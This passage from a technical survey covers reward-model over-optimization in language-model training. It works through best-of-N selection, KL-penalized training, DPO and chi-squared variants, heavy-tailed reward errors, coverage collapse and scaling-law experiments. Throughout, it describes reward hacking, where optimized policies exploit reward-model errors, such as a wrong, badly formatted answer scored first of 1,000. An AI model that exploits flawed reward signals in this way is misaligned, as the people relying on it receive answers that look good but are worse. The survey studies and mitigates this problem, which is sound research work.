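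They tested this on a small Llama model with the OASST reward model and trained the penalty only on GSM8K. The table shows the highest accuracy at any $N$ and the accuracy at $N=512$. BigBench-Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, mostly outside mathematics.

| Selection by | GSM8K, peak | GSM8K, $N=512$ | BigBench-Hard, peak | BigBench-Hard, $N=512$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
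| Reward model and penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. But choosing the most typical response, without using the reward model's score, did almost as well there and much better on BigBench-Hard. Most of the benefit seems to come from avoiding atypical responses, and adding this reward model's score can make results worse. Part of the benefit may just come from better formatting. In one example from the paper, the reward model ranked a response first out of 1,000 even though it was wrong and ignored the required answer format. The penalty moved it down to 996th place.

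A simpler remedy is soft best-of-N, which picks one of the $N$ responses at random, with probability proportional to an exponential function of its score. A temperature setting controls how strongly the method favors high scores. Aminian and colleagues find in theory and experiments that this reduces over-optimization, especially when the reward model is poor. Their measure of error equals the mean squared error when the choice is completely random, and approaches the largest squared error on any response as the choice becomes greedy.

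*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds the same problem in models that control robots. As $N$ grows, selection increasingly favors candidates whose scores are too high. Soft selection helped only modestly, and no single temperature was best on both of the study's performance measures under every type of scoring error.

### Measuring success by win rate

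Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, question whether best-of-N is suboptimal by the measure that matters in practice. They measure success by win rate, the probability that a response beats a random one from the base policy, with a tie counting as half a win. They measure the reward model's quality by its pairwise error $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, the share of pairs of base-policy responses it ranks in the wrong order. A pair that is tied under only one of the true and learned rewards counts as half an error. Without ties, $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ is 1 minus the ranking accuracy from the first section.

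With a perfect reward model and no ties, best-of-N has a win rate of $N/(N+1)$ against a single new response, because it loses only when the new response is the best of all $N+1$. Best-of-9 therefore wins 90 percent of the time and best-of-99 wins 99 percent. No method can improve on best-of-99's win rate by more than one percentage point, however rare and valuable the responses it finds.

For an imperfect reward model, the proof by Sriraman and Block shows that the win rate of best-of-N falls short of that of $\pi^*$ by at most

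$$\mathcal E_M+(M+N)\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}+\tfrac12e^{-N/M},\qquad \mathcal E_M=\sum_y\max\{0,\ \pi^*(y)-M\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\},$$

for any cap $M\ge1$. The quantity $\mathcal E_M$ is the part of the probability of $\pi^*$ that exceeds $M$ times the base policy's. For the policy with density ratios of 2 and 100, it is 0.05 at $M=50$ and zero at $M=100$. If no ratio exceeds 10 and the pairwise error is 0.1 percent, then 69 responses bring best-of-N to within about 8 percentage points of $\pi^*$.

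They also prove that for every algorithm, there is a problem on which its loss is at least a constant times the smallest value of $\mathcal E_M+M\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ over all $M$. With $N=M\ln(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}})$, the first bound matches this up to a logarithmic factor, so tuned best-of-N is essentially optimal when measured by win rate.

The two results don't contradict each other. Earlier lower bounds relied on responses that are very rare under the base policy but contribute a lot to the average reward, and such responses barely affect the win rate. Suppose one in 1,000 of the base policy's responses has a reward of 100 and the rest have rewards between 0 and 1. A policy that always gives a response with reward 100 beats the base policy 99.95 percent of the time. A policy that picks at random from the top 1 percent of responses beats it 99.5 percent of the time, but its average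 reward is only about one-ninth as high.

### Choosing from the top 1/M

A large $N$ can cause reward hacking even when the reward model ranks almost all pairs of responses correctly. Suppose one response in 10,000 is worthless but gets the highest score, and the reward model ranks all the others correctly. The pairwise error is only 0.02 percent, but best-of-10,000 returns a worthless response 63 percent of the time.

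As a remedy, Sriraman and Block propose drawing $N$ responses, ranking them by score and returning a random one from the top $1/M$. With $M=100$, the rule returns a random response from the top 1%.

| Responses drawn | Win rate, best-of-N | Win rate, random choice from top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| 1,000 | 90.4% | 98.5% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 98.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.0% | 98.5% |

The two methods are identical as long as $N$ is at most $M$. Beyond that, the density ratio of best-of-N keeps growing with $N$, while that of the new rule stays at about $M$. Its win rate falls short of that of $\pi^*$ by at most a constant times

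$$\mathcal E_M+M\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}+\frac1N,$$

and this bound only improves as $N$ grows. Like inference-time pessimism, the rule comes from maximizing the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy, but the penalty is proportional to $\mathcal E_M$ instead of the chi-squared divergence. It still needs a good choice of $M$, so Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual method when $N$ doesn't have to be very large.

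They also prove that inference-time pessimism can be arbitrarily worse than this rule by win rate, even with the best possible $\beta$. The probabilities in inference-time pessimism depend on the size of the scores, but win rate depends only on their order.

The guarantees are weaker when the opponent isn't the base policy. Public benchmarks often measure win rate against a strong model such as GPT-4. If that model is at most $L$ times as likely as the base policy to give any particular response, the bound multiplies the reward model's error by $L$. A strong model may often give responses that the base policy almost never produces, which makes $L$ so large that the bound is vacuous.

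### When each measure is apt

A small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a small mean squared error, or vice versa. If a reward model ranks every pair correctly, multiplying its scores by 10 keeps the pairwise error at zero and doesn't change which response best-of-N selects, but it can make the mean squared error huge. The mean squared error can also be small while the pairwise error is large, if many responses are almost equally good. Sriraman and Block give an example in which half the responses are clearly good, the rest are nearly worthless, and each score has a tiny random error. The mean squared error can be arbitrarily small, yet the reward model misorders at least 6 percent of pairs. It can't rank the nearly worthless responses correctly, but these mistakes hardly affect the average reward.

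Mean squared error and average reward are useful when the size of a difference matters and can be quantified. Suppose a medical chatbot's new answers are slightly better than the old ones 99 percent of the time and dangerous 1 percent of the time. Their win rate is 99 percent, because a dangerous answer counts as one loss, just like a slightly clumsy one. An average reward that gave enough weight to the danger would favor the old answers. Sriraman and Block prove that if rewards have no upper limit, the loss in average reward can be arbitrarily large even when both the pairwise error and $\mathcal E_M$ are close to zero.

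Win rate and pairwise error are suitable when all the evidence comes from comparisons, as it does for writing style or conversation. Developers train reward models on such comparisons and often evaluate the results by comparison too. Under the Bradley–Terry model, comparisons determine the size of differences in principle, but as noted earlier, measuring large differences can take exponentially many comparisons, far more than getting the order right.

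When every answer is either right or wrong, accuracy and win rate against the base policy rank methods in the same order. If a method is right with probability $a$ and the base policy with probability $b$, the win rate is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12(a-b)$, which increases with $a$. Results on GSM8K therefore can't determine which of the two theories describes best-of-N better. That would require a task with graded quality, and Huang and colleagues suggest judging whether a whole proof is correct as well as its final answer. Their one test on open-ended chat was too small and noisy to distinguish best-of-N from inference-time pessimism.

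## Policy training with a KL penalty

Best-of-N needs $N$ samples for every answer, whereas policy training changes the model so that it gives high-scoring responses by itself. For a single prompt, the KL-penalized objective from the first section is $\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and the policy that maximizes it has a closed form:

$$\pi_\beta(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}.$$

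To see why, solve this formula for the reward, which gives $\hat r=\beta\log(\pi_\beta/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$. Substituting that into the objective turns it into

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi_\beta$ and positive otherwise.

The solution is the base policy with its probabilities reweighted by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$. If $\beta=0.05$ and one response scores 0.35 higher than another, the reweighting multiplies the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's by about 1,100. Developers can't compute the normalizing constant $Z$, which sums over every possible response, so they use gradient steps to approach this policy.

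According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), the penalty's main purpose is to keep the policy near the reward model's training data, where the reward model's errors should be small. By the change-of-measure inequality in the previous section, the reward model's average error on a policy's responses is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{C_\pi}$, so the error stays small if the penalty keeps the coverage coefficient $C_\pi$ small. But as with best-of-N, a small KL divergence doesn't ensure a small coverage coefficient. Suppose a policy gives half its probability to a response that the base policy gives once in 2,000 samples, and otherwise behaves like the base policy. Its KL divergence is only 3.1, but its coverage coefficient is 500, so the average error can be 22 times $\varepsilon$.

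### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method from 2023, skips the reward model. It relies on the closed form in reverse: any policy $\pi$ is the KL-penalized optimum for the reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, plus a constant. Under the Bradley–Terry model only differences in reward matter, so the constant cancels, and developers can fit the policy directly to the comparisons by maximizing

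$$\sum\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right),$$

where $y^+$ is the response the rater preferred and $y^-$ the other one.

DPO fits a reward model in the usual way, but with the policy's log-ratios in place of the scores. If the set of possible policies matches the set of possible reward models, DPO ends at the same policy as fitting a reward model and then solving the KL-penalized problem exactly, so it has the same errors. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* points out that both methods treat the estimated reward as exact, so neither is pessimistic.

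DPO and training with a separate reward model can need different amounts of data. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) studies rewards that are linear in $d_R$ features and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in $d_P$ features, up to normalization. With $n$ comparisons, the statistical error is of order $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ with a separate reward model and $d_P/(\beta n)$ with DPO. Setting $\beta$ in proportion to $\sqrt{d_P/n}$ makes the DPO error of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, so if the policy has four times as many features as the reward, DPO needs about four times as many comparisons for the same error. DPO has the advantage when the true reward isn't linear in the features, because a separate reward model then adds an error that more data can't remove, while the corresponding term for DPO shrinks with $\beta$. Both methods do worse when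 the data cover the relevant features poorly.

### A rare response with a high score

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, give an example in which the KL penalty lets one bad score take over the policy. With 1,000 comparisons, it looks like this:

| Response | Base probability | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
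| Rare and excellent | 0.05% | 1 | 0 |
| Rare and worthless | 0.05% | 0 | 1 |
| Other | 49.9% | 0 | 0 |

The learner only has to infer which of the two rare responses is the excellent one. The compared responses come from the base policy, so about 14 percent of the time neither rare response appears in the data. Both possibilities then fit the data equally well, and the learner may select the wrong one, as in the table.

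No method can reliably find the excellent response from such data, but a policy could give the usual response every time, which has a coverage coefficient of only 2. The KL-penalized policy can do much worse, giving the rare worthless response 13 percent of the time with $\beta=0.1$ and 96 percent of the time with $\beta=0.05$.

The closed form is exponential in the reward, so if rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the density ratio $\pi_\beta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ can be as large as $e^{R/\beta}$, which is 485 million for $R=1$ and $\beta=0.05$. With a ratio that large, a high score can make almost any response common, even one that is very rare under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

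Huang, Zhan and colleagues add a chi-squared penalty, $\beta(C_\pi-1)/2$, to the KL penalty. The density ratio $z$ of the best policy then satisfies

$$z+\log z=\frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta},$$

where the constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. For large ratios the term $z$ dominates, so the ratio grows in proportion to the score instead of exponentially. It can't exceed $1+R/\beta$, which is 21 in this case. The table compares the two penalties in the example. The loss is relative to always giving the usual response.

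| $\beta$ | Worthless rare response, KL | Loss, KL | Worthless rare response, both penalties | Loss, both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1% | 0.043 | 0.2% | 0.105 |
| 0.1 | 12.8% | 0.067 | 0.3% | 0.022 |
| 0.05 | 95.7% | 0.478 | 0.5% | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.500 | 2.4% | 0.012 |

With a large $\beta$, both policies lose value because they stay too close to the base policy, whose responses are worthless half the time. Lowering $\beta$ fixes this, but the policy trained with only a KL penalty soon puts most of its probability on the overscored response.

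The example also reproduces a puzzling effect that people have observed in DPO, where training lowers the probability of both preferred and rejected responses. At $\beta=0.05$, the probability of the usual response falls from 50 to 4 percent, every other response in the data also becomes less likely, and the lost probability goes to a response that no rater has seen.

### Can a better choice of β save the KL penalty?

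In this example, the KL-penalized policy loses only 0.03 when $\beta$ is about 0.145. To construct a case where every $\beta$ fails, Huang, Zhan and colleagues add a second prompt, on which the usual response is better than the others by only $0.35/\ln n$, or 0.05 for $n = 1{,}000$ comparisons. With any $\beta$ large enough to be safe on the original prompt, the policy gives the usual response to the new prompt at most two thirds of the time.

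The average loss over the two prompts is at least 1/16 for a smaller $\beta$, however large $n$ is, and at least about $0.04/\ln n$ for a larger one. These losses occur with a probability of at least 6 percent, assuming that the learner picks the wrong reward function whenever both reward functions fit the data equally well. The bound for a larger $\beta$ is only about 0.003 for a million comparisons, but a trillion comparisons would only halve it, while a loss proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ would fall by a factor of 1,000.

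The same proof covers a variant of DPO that adds a term to keep the base policy's responses likely. Earlier guarantees for that variant required the set of reward functions or policies to be convex, which isn't true for neural networks.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

The combined penalty also works without a separate reward model. Chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) replaces $\log z$ in the DPO objective with $z+\log z$, where $z$ is again the density ratio, and caps the difference in implied reward between two responses. If $\beta=0.05$, a response that becomes 1,100 times as likely as under the base policy has an implied reward about 0.35 higher in DPO than a response whose probability stays the same. In χPO, the difference would be about 55, far more than is possible if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

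With a suitable $\beta$, Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that the regret of χPO against a policy $\pi^*$ is, with high probability, at most a constant times

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model can represent, $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure, and $V$ limits the differences in implied reward. The bound depends on the coverage of $\pi^*$ alone, whereas guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy that training could return. The proof resembles the one for inference-time pessimism.

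The guarantee requires that the compared responses come from the base policy and that the set of policies contain the best one under the combined penalty. The ideal $\beta$ again depends on the unknown $C_{\pi^*}$, and with a default $\beta$ the bound contains $C_{\pi^*}$ instead of $\sqrt{C_{\pi^*}}$. The factor $e^{2R}$ comes from the Bradley–Terry model and is about 22,000 for $R=5$. Without that model, raters may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The goal is then to find a policy that no other policy beats in direct comparison, and Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that good coverage of such a policy isn't enough to learn one.

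The χPO experiments trained a language model with one billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. The table shows how often GPT-4o rated the trained model's summaries above a baseline's.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
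| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO and DPO perform about equally at the standard setting of $\beta=0.05$ and one pass over the data. χPO does much better when training is longer or the penalty is weaker. But the same $\beta$ gives χPO a stronger total penalty, because χPO adds a chi-squared term to the KL term, and the test included no larger $\beta$ for DPO. The results therefore show that χPO is less sensitive to its settings, but they don't show that it would beat well-tuned DPO.

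### Data from other language models

Developers often train on comparisons of responses that other language models wrote. The UltraFeedback data set, for example, includes responses from GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders can't see. The base policy then doesn't match the distribution that the responses came from, so a KL penalty that keeps the trained policy near the base policy may not keep it among responses that the data are informative about.

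*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* proposes PEPO, which measures uncertainty by the disagreement among several policies. PEPO splits the comparisons into separate subsets and trains one policy on each, using a slightly more cautious version of DPO. It then weights each response by the lowest probability that any of these policies gives it, after adjusting for differences in their overall scale.

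Suppose two policies, already on the same scale, give three responses probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent and of 60, 5 and 35 percent. The lower probabilities for each response are 60, 5 and 10 percent. Dividing these by their sum, 75 percent, gives the combined policy's probabilities of 80, 7 and 13 percent. To sample from the combined policy, PEPO draws a response from one of the two policies and accepts it with probability equal to the response's lower probability divided by its probability under the policy it was drawn from. PEPO accepts 75 percent of draws in this example, and it needs more draws when the policies disagree more.

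PEPO's regret bound, like that of χPO, depends only on how well the data cover the policy PEPO is compared with. But the proof applies only to a finite table of prompts and responses, where nothing learned about one prompt carries over to another. The paper reports that PEPO outperformed DPO on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. The policies in PEPO's ensemble all start from the same base model, though, so they may share errors that can't be detected from disagreement among them, as in other ensembles.

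### Heavy-tailed errors

In the four-response example, rewards lie between 0 and 1. If scores have no practical upper limit, the KL penalty can fail more dramatically. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed if

$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{ax}\Pr(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every } a>0,$$

meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the learned rewards of the base policy's responses have a heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. Then for any target $M$ and any $\epsilon>0$, however small, some policy has an average learned reward above $M$ and a KL divergence below $\epsilon$.

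To construct it, choose a threshold $t$ and raise the total probability of responses scoring above $t$ to $c/t$, without changing their relative probabilities. Since each scores more than $t$, the average score rises by about $c$ or more. The KL divergence is approximately

$$\frac ct\,\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr(X>t)} .$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence goes to zero as $t$ increases. The table uses $c=10$ and compares a heavy tail, where the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$, with a light tail, where that chance is $e^{-t}$.

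| Threshold | Probability of exceeding it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In every row, the average score rises by about 15 with the heavy tail and 10 with the light one. In the last row, the policy behaves like the base policy 99,999 times out of 100,000. If the true rewards are light-tailed and the extreme scores are therefore errors, the policy's average true reward is almost the same as the base policy's.

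The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Strengthening the penalty doesn't rule them out, because with a heavy tail $Z$ is infinite for every $\beta$, so the penalized objective has no upper bound. The problem also arises without a KL penalty. Under slightly stronger conditions, including errors independent of the true rewards, Kwa and colleagues prove that if only responses scoring above a threshold are kept, the gain in average true reward approaches zero as the threshold rises.

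Light-tailed errors don't cause this damage if they are independent of true quality. The weight $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ is then the product of one factor for the true reward and one for the error, so the policy improves the true reward just as it would without errors. For example, if the true reward and the error are both standard normal and $\beta=0.5$, the average learned reward rises by 4 and the average true reward by 2. Kwa and colleagues prove that as $\beta$ goes to zero, the true reward grows without limit if it has no upper bound.

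Independence between the errors and the true reward matters as much as light tails. In one example, true rewards are standard normal and the scores are exact, except for responses with a true reward between −1 and 1, where the errors have a standard deviation of 2. Most of the highest scores then go to these mediocre responses, so requiring ever higher scores never raises the average true reward much above 1.

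### The tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the score distributions of two public reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and Starling, which has 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 random strings of tokens were approximately normally distributed, as were Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous, but random strings are a poor stand-in for the output of a real base policy.

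Because sampling rarely finds extreme scores, they also searched for high-scoring strings directly. The best one scored about 1.9 points above the Llama model's average, but its probability under that model was about $e^{-1340}$. A policy that gave this string 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 from the Llama model and raise the average score by only 0.02. Selecting high-scoring responses from the Llama model would raise the average far more for the same divergence.

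These measurements suggest that neither model had tails heavy enough to cause the failure. They can't rule out such tails, because 16,000 samples provide little information about responses that appear once in a billion, and the search covered a tiny part of all possible strings. The measurements were also of scores rather than errors, although light-tailed scores usually mean light-tailed errors.

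A cap on the reward prevents the failure, but it can distort the objective if extreme outcomes matter, as they do in stock trading. It also doesn't prevent the failure in the four-response example. Kwa and colleagues think over-optimization with light-tailed reward models probably occurs because errors are not independent of true quality.

### Losing the best response with a correct reward

Policy training can also go wrong when the reward is exactly right. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 10 percent, and a good one has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 50 percent. The remaining 40 percent is spread over a huge number of worthless responses. Each response has its own parameter, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that parameter. A gradient step then changes each parameter in proportion to

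$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\mathbb E_\pi[r]\big).$$

The average reward is 0.55, so the gradient is 0.045 for the best response's parameter and 0.175 for the good one's. The good response gains faster because it is more common, and the best response loses probability even though it has the highest reward. When the average reward reaches 0.87, the probability of the best response has fallen to about 1 percent. Its parameter then changes even more slowly, so recovery takes a very long time.

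Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, call this coverage collapse and prove that it can be extreme. For any small $\epsilon$, they construct a problem with one prompt in which the base policy gives an optimal response at least one time in six, so best-of-26 would return an optimal response 99 percent of the time. But during training, the probability of an optimal response falls to about $e^{-1/\sqrt\epsilon}$, ignoring constants in the exponent, before the policy gets permanently within $\epsilon$ of the best reward. The number of training steps needed to get there grows at least in proportion to the inverse of that probability.

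The proof uses the true reward and exact gradients, so the problem is in the search, not in reward-model error or sampling noise. More human comparisons wouldn't help. The problem was also in the search with the erroneous oracles discussed earlier, but here even the values are exact.

A KL penalty towards the base policy doesn't prevent the collapse either. For the policy to get within $\epsilon$ of the best reward, $\beta$ has to be of order $\epsilon$ or smaller, and such a weak penalty acts too late. With $\beta=0.01$, when a response has become 100 times less likely than under the base policy, the penalty adds only about 0.05 to its effective reward.

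### Resetting the reference policy

The remedy that Huang, Jiang and colleagues study is to train in rounds. Each round has a strong KL penalty towards the current policy instead of the original base policy. The policy can't move far in one round, which keeps optimal responses from becoming rare, but the small improvements add up. If training solves every round exactly, the policy after $t$ rounds is

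$$\pi_t(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)/\beta},$$

and its regret against the best possible policy is at most $\beta\ln(C)/t$, where $C$ is the average over prompts of 1 divided by the base policy's chance of an optimal response. With $C=6$ and $\beta=1$, about 180 rounds bring the regret below 0.01. If each round is only slightly inexact, a similar bound still holds, and for most prompts the policy keeps giving optimal responses at least half as often as the base policy did.

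Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that several simplified versions of common training methods then need only polynomially many samples and gradient steps. The proofs assume policies built on fixed features and treat each response as a single unit rather than a sequence of tokens. Training procedures for DeepSeek and Kimi models already include such resets. Even when DPO collects new responses during training, it remains prone to collapse if it keeps the original base policy as the reference.

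Resets make the search easier, but they remove the limit on how far the policy can move from the base policy. By the formula above, $t$ exact rounds with coefficient $\beta$ produce the same policy as a single round with coefficient $\beta/t$. If the reward is learned, its errors influence the policy more with every round. In the four-response example with $\beta=1$, the policy gives the worthless rare response 13 percent of the time after 10 rounds and 96 percent after 20.

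## Measured over-optimization of reward models

The theory so far shows that optimizing a reward model can lower true quality, but not how often or how soon this happens. To measure either, researchers need the true quality of thousands of responses, many from heavily optimized policies, and collecting that many human ratings is expensive.

### The gold-model experiment

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the expense of human judgments by using a large reward model instead. They treated the scores of this 6-billion-parameter "gold" model as true quality. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of the pairs. Then they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each smaller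 reward model, using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks.

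| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| $d$ at the peak | $\alpha/(2\beta)$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Gain at the peak | $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| KL at which the gain is back to zero | 4 times the KL at the peak | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

The KL divergence of best-of-N grows only about as fast as $\ln N$, so the gain declines slowly after its peak. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, for example, the gain peaks at 1.00 when $N$ is about 147. It is still 0.95 at $N=1{,}000$ and 0.66 at $N=60{,}000$, and reaches zero at about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to $N=1{,}000$, and it accurately predicted the results at $N=60{,}000$. Their formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at $d=0$, and they note that it probably fails near that point.

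Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other. Adding a KL penalty didn't change the gold score at a given KL divergence; it only kept the policy from moving further, as early stopping would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

DPO and related methods follow a similar curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by win rates judged by GPT-4 and found that the formula for reinforcement learning fit them well. But a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-N formula, fit about equally well, so these data don't favor either formula.

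### Reward-model size and number of comparisons

Larger reward models allowed more optimization before the gold score fell. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for all sizes, while $\beta$ decreased roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. A modest decrease in $\beta$ moves the peak substantially, because the peak's position depends exponentially on $1/\beta$. With $\alpha=1$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL of 7.4 to 20 and raises the gain there from 1.36 to 1.79.

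A language model with 6 billion parameters and a smaller one reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL, so the larger model didn't over-optimize sooner. It gained less than the smaller one because it started from a higher gold score.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance, and optimizing against them achieved little. Beyond that, more data raised the gold score and reduced over-optimization, and larger reward models generally improved faster. Reusing the same data barely helped. The validation loss, which is 0.693 for random guessing, was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four, but 0.655 after one pass through 8,000 different comparisons. Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean formula for how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the amount of data.

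### A larger study of data size

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for such a formula with newer models. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and they trained Qwen3 reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The training data contained 300 pairs of responses to each of up to 1,000 prompts, so the number of comparisons $M$ ranged from 600 to 300,000. They ran best-of-N with each reward model on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score it reached at any $N$ up to 8,192.

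This peak gain grew approximately linearly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$. For the smallest reward model, a linear fit in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation, compared with 99.0 percent for $\ln M$, 80.3 percent for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1 percent for $M$ itself. The smallest model's results fit $\sqrt{\ln M}$ and $\ln M$ about equally well, but those of the two larger models fit $\sqrt{\ln M}$ better. Under the $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fit, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons adds about 12 percent less to the peak gain than going from 1,000 to 10,000. The pattern persisted when random noise changed a third of the labels, and when the optimizer reweighted responses as an ideal KL-penalized policy would.

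The close fit from 600 comparisons upwards makes a threshold at 2,000 unlikely. However, Aouad and colleagues increased $M$ by adding prompts, so their smallest data set covered only two prompts. The experiment therefore doesn't show what effect more comparisons for the same prompts would have.

They also derive the formula from a simple model in which the true rewards of responses are independent and normal, with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy with a KL divergence of at most $K$ then has a gain of at most

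$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the chance that a given response is a possible answer to the current prompt. The limit from $K$ applies even if the optimizer knows every reward. The limit from $M$ arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and nothing is known about the others. The best of $2M$ normal draws is on average at most $\sqrt{2\ln 2M}$ standard deviations above the mean, by the same limit as for the optimizer's curse. If $p=1$, raising $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raises this limit by only 37 percent. The model suggests that the KL budget should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

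The model explains why the gain has a ceiling, but not why true reward would decline. Its proof that the bound is nearly achievable uses the posterior mean as the reward model, and optimizing a correct posterior mean harder never lowers the average true reward. Taken literally, the model also predicts no gain in the experiment, because none of the test responses appeared in the training data. Aouad and colleagues treat $p$ as a rough measure of how well the data generalize across prompts, but the model does not explain how a reward model generalizes to new responses.

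### Human ratings

In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) tested the rising part of the curve against human judgment. They used collections of summaries, translations and stories that several people had already rated. One rater's scores, or GPT-4o's, served as the learned objective, and the average of the other human ratings served as the true one. They then gave more weight to items with high scores, as an ideal KL-penalized policy would, and measured the change in the average human rating.

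For a small KL divergence, they prove that the gain is approximately

$$A\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}+B\,\mathrm{KL},\qquad A=\sqrt2\,\rho\,\sigma_J,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores and the human ratings, and $\sigma_J$ is the standard deviation of the ratings. This is the best-of-N formula of Gao and colleagues, except that $B$ can be positive. With a correlation of 0.6 and a KL of 0.1, the first term is 0.27 standard deviations.

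Choi and colleagues estimated $A$ and $B$ from 30 percent of the items and predicted the gain on the rest. At a KL of 0.1, the average error was between 4 and 17 percent of the average gain, depending on the data set. These results support the square-root rise with real human ratings, but they don't reach the peak. Most of the tests stop at a KL of 0.1, which is less than the KL of best-of-2 (about 0.19). Actual training may also gain less than the formula predicts. When Choi and colleagues trained a language model with DPO and evaluated it with a separate reward model, the gain was about half that of the ideal policy at the same KL.

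### Answers that can be checked

For tasks with verifiable answers, no gold model is necessary. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express the accuracy of best-of-N as

$$V(N)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du,$$

where $Q(u)$ is the share of correct answers among those at quantile $u$ of the reward model's scores for a prompt. At $N=64$, half of the weight lies in about the top 1 percent of scores. They prove that $V$ can't have more turning points than $Q$. If a higher score always means a higher chance of being correct, best-of-N therefore never gets worse as $N$ grows.

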